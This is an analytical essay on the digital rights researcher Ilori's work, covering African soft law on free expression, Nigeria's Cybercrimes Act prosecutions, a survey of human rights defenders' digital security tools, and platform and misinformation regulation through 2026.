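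The Declaration is soft law, so a state does not breach a treaty merely by ignoring it. In *Protecting digital rights through soft law*, Ilori (2024) argues that it still deserves serious weight. He describes a three-year process in which 15 experts drafted the text, the Commission invited comments from every state party and the public, and participants at workshops in Mozambique, Namibia and The Gambia reviewed the result. In his view, this process answers the usual complaint that soft law lacks legitimacy. In the postcolonial article, he calls the Declaration "near-binding", partly because it requires states to report on their compliance under article 62 of the Charter.

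That seems too strong. A duty to report only requires a government to send a document, which it can do regularly while prosecuting journalists. Ilori also cites principle 4 of the Declaration to argue that the Declaration can't conflict with domestic law because international standards prevail. But the Declaration doesn't bind states, so its own text can't place it above their laws. The better argument is that the Charter does bind states, and the Declaration is the Commission's considered view of what the Charter means. A judge can use it as an interpretation of the Charter without treating it as a treaty.

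Ilori's best evidence that soft law changes what states do is the Commission's Model Law on Access to Information. By his count, four African countries had dedicated access-to-information laws when the Commission adopted the model in 2013, and more than half had them by 2022. The Commission supported the model with an implementation plan that began in six pilot countries. Ilori rightly accepts that other factors may have contributed, since there's no comparison with what countries would have done without the model.

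The precedent may also be too favourable a comparison. A model law gives legislators a ready text, and a government can pass an access law, take credit for it and then answer requests slowly, but repealing sedition laws takes away a power that officials use. Nigeria blocked Twitter from June 2021 to January 2022, less than two years after the Commission adopted the Declaration, and Ilori notes that no law supported the ban.

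He also wants the Commission to write an implementation plan for the Declaration, starting with pilot countries. The plan would include repeals, training for judges, a dedicated desk in each national human rights institution, and translation into Swahili and other African languages. He mentions national AI plans as a possible measure but doesn't develop the idea. With such a plan, the Commission could at least check whether pilot countries reform faster than others. It would be sensible to begin with countries whose courts or legislators already want the old offences gone.

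### A communal alternative

Ilori wants both states and platforms to follow international human rights law. The legal scholar Yohannes Ayalew doubts that this law is a good enough basis for content moderation in Africa. In *A Third-World Critique of the Human Rights-Based Approach to Content Moderation* (2024), he objects that the law centres on the individual, while many African societies put more weight on the community. He adds that Meta's human rights policy lists UN and labour instruments but not the African Charter, and that platforms neglect most African languages.

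Ayalew proposes that moderators also weigh collective rights and the duties to others in articles 27 to 29 of the Charter. When deciding whether to remove a hateful post, they would consider the harm to the targeted community as well as the speaker's freedom. He wasn't answering Ilori, and the two agree on a good deal, including that the 2019 Declaration is valuable and that platforms neglect African users. They differ about the international norms, which Ilori finds close to indigenous African ideas and Ayalew finds too individualistic.

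The complaint about languages is an objection to how little companies spend, and it would apply under any theory of rights. The proposal on duties is riskier. Ayalew concedes that its scope is broad, and a government would like to invoke a broad duty to the community against a critic. International law already allows limits to protect other people's rights, which covers much of what he wants. His point about Meta's policy is harder to answer, and adding the African Charter to the policy would take the company very little effort.

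### Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act up to 2026

Several of Ilori's claims can be checked against later events in Nigeria. In March 2022, the ECOWAS Court again ruled against section 24 of the Cybercrimes Act, calling it "arbitrary, vague, and repressive", according to The Polis Project's *Policing Speech*. The court's judgments were binding, but Nigeria did not amend the section until 2024, nearly two years later. The amendment dropped "annoyance" and narrowed the offence to messages that are pornographic or likely to cause a breakdown of law and order.

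The amendment process was nearly the opposite of the one in Ilori's thesis. The Senate passed the amendment on 21 December 2023 and the House on 14 February 2024. PLAC's *Cybercrimes Amendment Act Exposes Lapses in Legislative Process* describes public anger at its fast, secretive passage and the lack of public participation. Freedom House found that police kept detaining journalists under the old, broader definition after the amendment.

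By September 2026, Obiora Egwuatu, a Federal High Court judge in Abuja, was calling cyberstalking charges a "new oil well" for the police. Nnochiri (2026), in *What is the cost of freedom of expression*, reports that when a prosecutor opposed bail for a young man detained over a social media post, the judge reminded the prosecutor that such offences are ordinarily bailable. Bail can still be expensive. Ede (2026), in *Court grants Sowore N200 million bail in alleged cybercrime trial*, reports that in June a court set bail for the activist Omoyele Sowore at 200 million naira and required a traditional ruler from his community as one of the guarantors.

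The case of Daniel Ojukwu comes closest to the pattern Ilori describes. Ojukwu, a reporter at Nigeria's Foundation for Investigative Journalism, had alleged that a presidential aide's office paid a restaurant 147 million naira to build classrooms. Police held him for about ten days in May 2024, according to THISDAY's *Cybercrimes Act as Weapon Against Journalism* (2026), and later filed 12 charges. On 10 November 2026, a court sent him to prison to await a bail hearing. allAfrica's *Nigerian Court Detains Journalist Daniel Ojukwu On Cybercrime Charges* (2026) reported that the charges combined cybercrime with criminal defamation. The prosecution thus used a colonial offence and its online successor against the same reporting, seven years after the Declaration called for an end to criminal defamation.

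On 1 December, the police replaced those charges with five under the amended Cybercrimes Act. Ojukwu collapsed in court, and the judge sent him to hospital and ordered the foundation's founder, Fisayo Soyombo, into custody, according to allAfrica's *Nigerian Journalist Daniel Ojukwu Slumps in Court, Judge Orders Fisayo Soyombo Remanded* (2026). The Act's narrower wording did not prevent two journalists from being detained before trial.

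A bill to amend the Act again, HB 2740, passed its first reading in the House in April 2026, before any debate on its principles. According to allAfrica's report on the bill, it would move disputes over reputation or alleged falsehood in public-interest reporting to the civil courts, and let only a court decide whether a statement was false. One clause rules out prosecution even where a publication poses a demonstrable threat to life. Under the Declaration, states should prohibit speech that advocates violence, so legislators would do well to remove that clause. The bill's repeal provision applies only to the Cybercrimes Act, so criminal defamation would remain in the older codes.

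## Work with HURIDOCS, the UN Human Rights Office and Human Rights Watch, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Ilori began a research fellowship on how activists and journalists threatened by cybercrime laws protect their messages and files. HURIDOCS, a non-profit that builds tools for documenting human rights abuses, hosted him. The Open Technology Fund, a US organisation that supports work against online censorship and surveillance, funded the fellowship. Fellows in the fund's Information Controls Fellowship Program work full-time with a host for three, six, nine or twelve months, according to Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group. Ilori was reading sources for the project by August 2024 and published his final report in July 2025, so he probably held one of the longer fellowships.

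Ilori asked whether digital security tools met the needs of human rights defenders, a term he uses for activists, journalists and digital security trainers, among others. He also asked whether better communication with developers would improve the tools. HURIDOCS's project brief, *Understanding the use of digital security tools by human rights defenders* (2024), lists the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Kenya, Senegal and Zimbabwe as case studies. It also includes plans for workshops where defenders and developers would design tools together. In the final report, Ilori mentions one meeting to discuss the findings and includes joint design only as a recommendation.

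### The survey of human rights defenders

*Use of digital security tools by human rights defenders in African contexts* (Ilori, 2025) draws on a survey of 41 defenders, about ten in each country, and on follow-up interviews with some of them. More than half of the defenders were women. Ilori also surveyed the developers of 11 tools. Twelve local organisations, which he leaves unnamed, helped spread the findings.

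About 65% of the defenders believed that the state was watching them, and 85% said that the political environment harmed their work. One Kenyan reported replacing a phone after repeated tapping. A Congolese defender feared the military authorities who run North Kivu and Ituri provinces. Ilori asked people whether they believed they were under surveillance, so the 65% figure does not show how many actually were. The belief itself does harm, because people who think the police are listening will say less on the phone, whether or not they are right.

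The report has less evidence of actual interception. Ilori cites figures from Orange, one of the DRC's largest internet providers, which received 981 requests for customer data in 2017 and 1,228 in 2022. Requests to intercept communications fell from 26 to 18. These figures don't show how many requests concerned defenders, and they exclude any interception a government carries out with its own spyware, which doesn't require a request to the provider.

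Every respondent used email, and 85% used platforms such as Facebook and WhatsApp. Only half used the encrypted messaging app Signal. A Senegalese defender considered WhatsApp unsafe but said people have to use it to reach others in Senegal, because few there have Signal. Better design wouldn't solve this, because a messaging app is nearly useless to someone whose contacts don't have it. Ilori could have examined the danger more closely, though. WhatsApp also encrypts messages end to end, so the main benefit of switching to Signal is that the company running the app learns less about who is talking to whom. Neither app protects someone whose phone the police have unlocked or infected with spyware.

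Access was a major problem for 80% of the defenders. One of them, working 90 kilometres from Kinshasa near the scene of killings, was trying to install Signal where there was no network. Defenders asked for tools that were easy to use, cheap, secure, available in local languages and able to work offline. Some tools in Ilori's survey already work offline. Butter Box, for example, broadcasts its own Wi-Fi network, which people nearby can use to install apps and chat. So a suitable tool may already exist for some defenders but not have reached them. Ilori doesn't report how many defenders had heard of Butter Box, a figure that would have helped show whether design or distribution was the bigger problem.

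Most defenders (60%) had never dealt with a developer, while 90% of the developers said they were open to regular collaboration. That figure may overstate their willingness, since it is easy to say yes to a researcher. Among the developers, 70% said they responded to user feedback, 20% lacked the money to do so, and 10% didn't consider it a priority. The developer percentages fit ten respondents better than eleven, perhaps because one team makes two of the tools, so a single answer moves each figure by ten points. HURIDOCS develops Uwazi, one of the tools surveyed. The shortage of money and staff is a harder constraint than willingness, and Ilori's request for long-term donor funding for tools probably matters more than his call for workshops.

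In *How human rights defenders are faring with digital security tools*, Ilori (2025) assigns responsibility to civil society groups and governments as well as to defenders and developers. He wants civil society groups to provide continuous training, since only 20% of the defenders described their skills as advanced, and governments to reform their surveillance practices. The full report also recommends that governments repeal laws that criminalise encryption and publish information on surveillance requests. Some of these are the governments the respondents feared, so training and tools seem more likely to help for now.

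Ilori accepts that 41 people can't represent Africa, and he proposes following the same respondents over several years. He doesn't explain how he found them. If he found them through established organisations, the survey may understate the problem. One Zimbabwean respondent, a civil society leader, had internet access but said that women working in rural communities had no reliable connection or suitable devices. HURIDOCS's *Webinar & launch of research report* lists defenders from the DRC, Kenya and Zimbabwe on the programme for the online launch on 24 July 2025.

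During the fellowship, Ilori and HURIDOCS's digital security lead also wrote a short security guide in English, French and Spanish, according to HURIDOCS. HURIDOCS's *Basic digital security information for human rights defenders* (2024) covers phones, computers and physical surroundings. Its advice includes hiding message text in phone notifications, encrypting a computer's whole disk, avoiding abandoned USB sticks, and using an app rather than SMS for the second step of a login. The advice is sensible, but the survey showed that some of it is hard to follow. For instance, the guide recommends the latest operating system, but many defenders have old phones and expensive mobile data.

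### The B-Tech Project and the UN Guiding Principles

When Greene interviewed him in 2024, Ilori was also an adviser to the B-Tech Africa Project at the UN Human Rights Office. Human Rights Watch describes him as a former expert consultant to the office who advised on "various tech and human rights initiatives". Neither account gives dates for the work or names a publication he worked on.

The wider B-Tech Project applies the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to technology. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Principles in 2011. Under them, states have a duty to use laws, policies and courts to protect people from abuses by companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, even where local law requires less. People whose rights a company has harmed should be able to get a remedy. The Principles are not a treaty, so a company can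 ignore them without breaking any law unless a state has written them into its own laws.

Companies are supposed to meet their responsibility through human rights due diligence, which means continuously finding and dealing with the harm they may do. A social media company expecting a tense election would first ask local groups how its service could make matters worse and check whether its moderators could read the languages people would post in. It would then act on the answers, perhaps by hiring moderators or changing which posts it recommended. During the campaign it would track whether the changes were working, and afterwards it would publish what it had found and done. It would also help repair any harm it had caused. If Facebook had done this well in Nigeria, it would have asked how its false-information labels might go wrong during a protest before they did in October 2020.

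B-Tech also published three papers on generative AI in November 2023: one on responsible development, one classifying possible harms to human rights, and one on company practice. The UN B-Tech Project's announcement, *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023), does not name Ilori. It recommends that states use a "smart-mix" of regulation, guidance, incentives and transparency requirements.

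The Africa project held a session in Lusaka in October 2025 on including technology in national action plans on business and human rights. Nadhifah Muhamad of CIPESA reports that Damilola Olawuyi, a member of the UN working group on the subject, urged African states to include rules for AI in those plans. At a B-Tech event in Geneva in July 2026, Pria Chetty of the policy institute Research ICT Africa argued that a product can comply fully with the law where it was designed and still fail the community that receives it. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* describes Chetty's proposal to write human rights obligations into the technical specifications that product teams already use. Ilori had made a similar complaint about platforms that take little interest in the African countries they serve.

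### Misinformation laws and the duties of companies

Greene asked Ilori who should regulate misinformation. Ilori said that governments should bring platforms, journalists and others together to work out what would help in a particular country, rather than regulate it themselves. He thinks laws against misinformation have led to the arrest and harassment of journalists and activists without solving anything. In his thesis he had also wanted many parties to help write rules on online harms, but he expected those rules to become statutes eventually. He now seems more sceptical of legislation, at least on misinformation. He still accepts legal limits on hate speech, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

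A court ruling in Kenya gives him some support. The Court of Appeal struck down two sections of the country's cybercrime law that punished "false" or "misleading" information, finding them too broad, as ARTICLE 19 (2026), a free expression organisation, told the African Commission. But President William Ruto had signed amendments to the same law in October 2025. These allow a committee of mostly security officials to order the removal of content without going to court, according to International IDEA (2025), an intergovernmental organisation that works on democracy. Human Rights Watch's *Kenya* (2025) called on the authorities to repeal the overbroad provisions.

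Kenyan officials say that the amendments will help them fight terrorism, cybercrime and SIM-swap fraud, in which a criminal takes over someone's phone number. They have a point about fraud, which dialogue between stakeholders will not stop, but a government can prosecute it without letting security officials decide which political posts stay online. The amendments also show a risk in Ilori's preference for removing particular posts over shutting down the internet, because even a narrow removal order can be an abuse if it comes from the officials whom the post criticises.

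The better case for legislation concerns what companies do, rather than what users say. Ilori told Greene that a country good enough to make money from is good enough for a company to respect human rights in. He wants platforms to:

- explain how they remove posts, how users can appeal, and how someone gets redress after a wrongful removal;
- learn what sets off misinformation in each country, such as elections, conflicts and protests, and treat these as early warnings;
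- bring their community standards into line with international human rights law.

A company can refuse all of this. In 2020, Facebook did not directly answer Ilori's question about preventing another labelling error. A law could require much of it without criminalising any speech. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, obliges online platforms to give users reasons when they remove posts and, in most cases, a way to appeal. Voluntary schemes first reach the companies that are already willing to take part. Muhamad reports that an initiative encouraging companies to disclose how they use AI had attracted about 1,000 of them, but that its organisers still struggled to persuade some companies to accept help reducing the risks.

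Ilori warned Greene that governments could use platform regulation against their critics. That is a good reason to make the regulator independent and not let it decide on individual posts. It is a weaker reason to leave companies entirely in charge of their own procedures, especially since Ilori named their control over which speech to promote or demote as one of the region's most pressing free speech problems.

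### What he has said about AI

Ilori has said little publicly about AI and does not appear to have published anything mainly about it. He told Greene that B-Tech was examining how the Guiding Principles apply to generative AI and what policymakers should look for when they regulate it, but he did not offer answers of his own. In the 2025 report on digital security, he wrote that defenders face unprecedented surveillance risks when governments combine facial recognition, biometrics and AI, but he did not examine any such system.

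Ilori was most definite about labels on problematic posts. He wanted platforms to apply them accurately, and stressed that he was "not speaking about using automated tools". Facebook's software had put false labels on #EndSARS images, which helps to explain why. Still, people could hardly find every copy of a false image by hand on a platform that size. It would be more practical to have them check the software's matches, particularly during the elections and protests that Ilori wants platforms to prepare for.

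### Human Rights Watch

Ilori is now a senior researcher in Human Rights Watch's Technology, Rights and Investigations Division. His staff page gives no start date, but he probably joined between the July 2025 launch, where HURIDOCS presented him as an Open Technology Fund fellow, and 15 January 2026, by which time Human Rights Watch was quoting him as a senior researcher. In July 2026 the Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria still listed him as a postdoctoral fellow and project coordinator. That listing is out of date, since HURIDOCS says he held the postdoctoral post before his HURIDOCS fellowship.

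Ilori has no known publication under his own byline at Human Rights Watch up to December 2026, although the organisation often quotes its researchers in unsigned news releases. On 13 January 2026, two days before Uganda's general election, the country's communications regulator ordered providers to cut public access to the internet. Hospitals, banks, utilities and the electoral commission kept limited access, according to APAnews' *Uganda shuts down internet as Museveni seeks another term*. In Human Rights Watch's *Uganda blanket internet shutdown violates rights* (2026), Ilori called for internet access to be restored immediately and for a clear commitment against future shutdowns. He said that access to information and free expression matter especially during elections.

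The government said it was preventing disinformation, one of the justifications Ilori had rejected when he spoke to Greene. The exemptions made the shutdown less harmful than a total blackout, but they did little to help voters check rumours. Human rights lawyers have since sued the regulator and telecoms companies including MTN and Airtel in Kampala's High Court, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Did Uganda’s internet shutdowns during elections backfire?*. Under the Guiding Principles, a government order doesn't end a company's responsibility to respect human rights. But a provider that refuses such an order may lose its licence, so the companies will probably argue that they had no choice.
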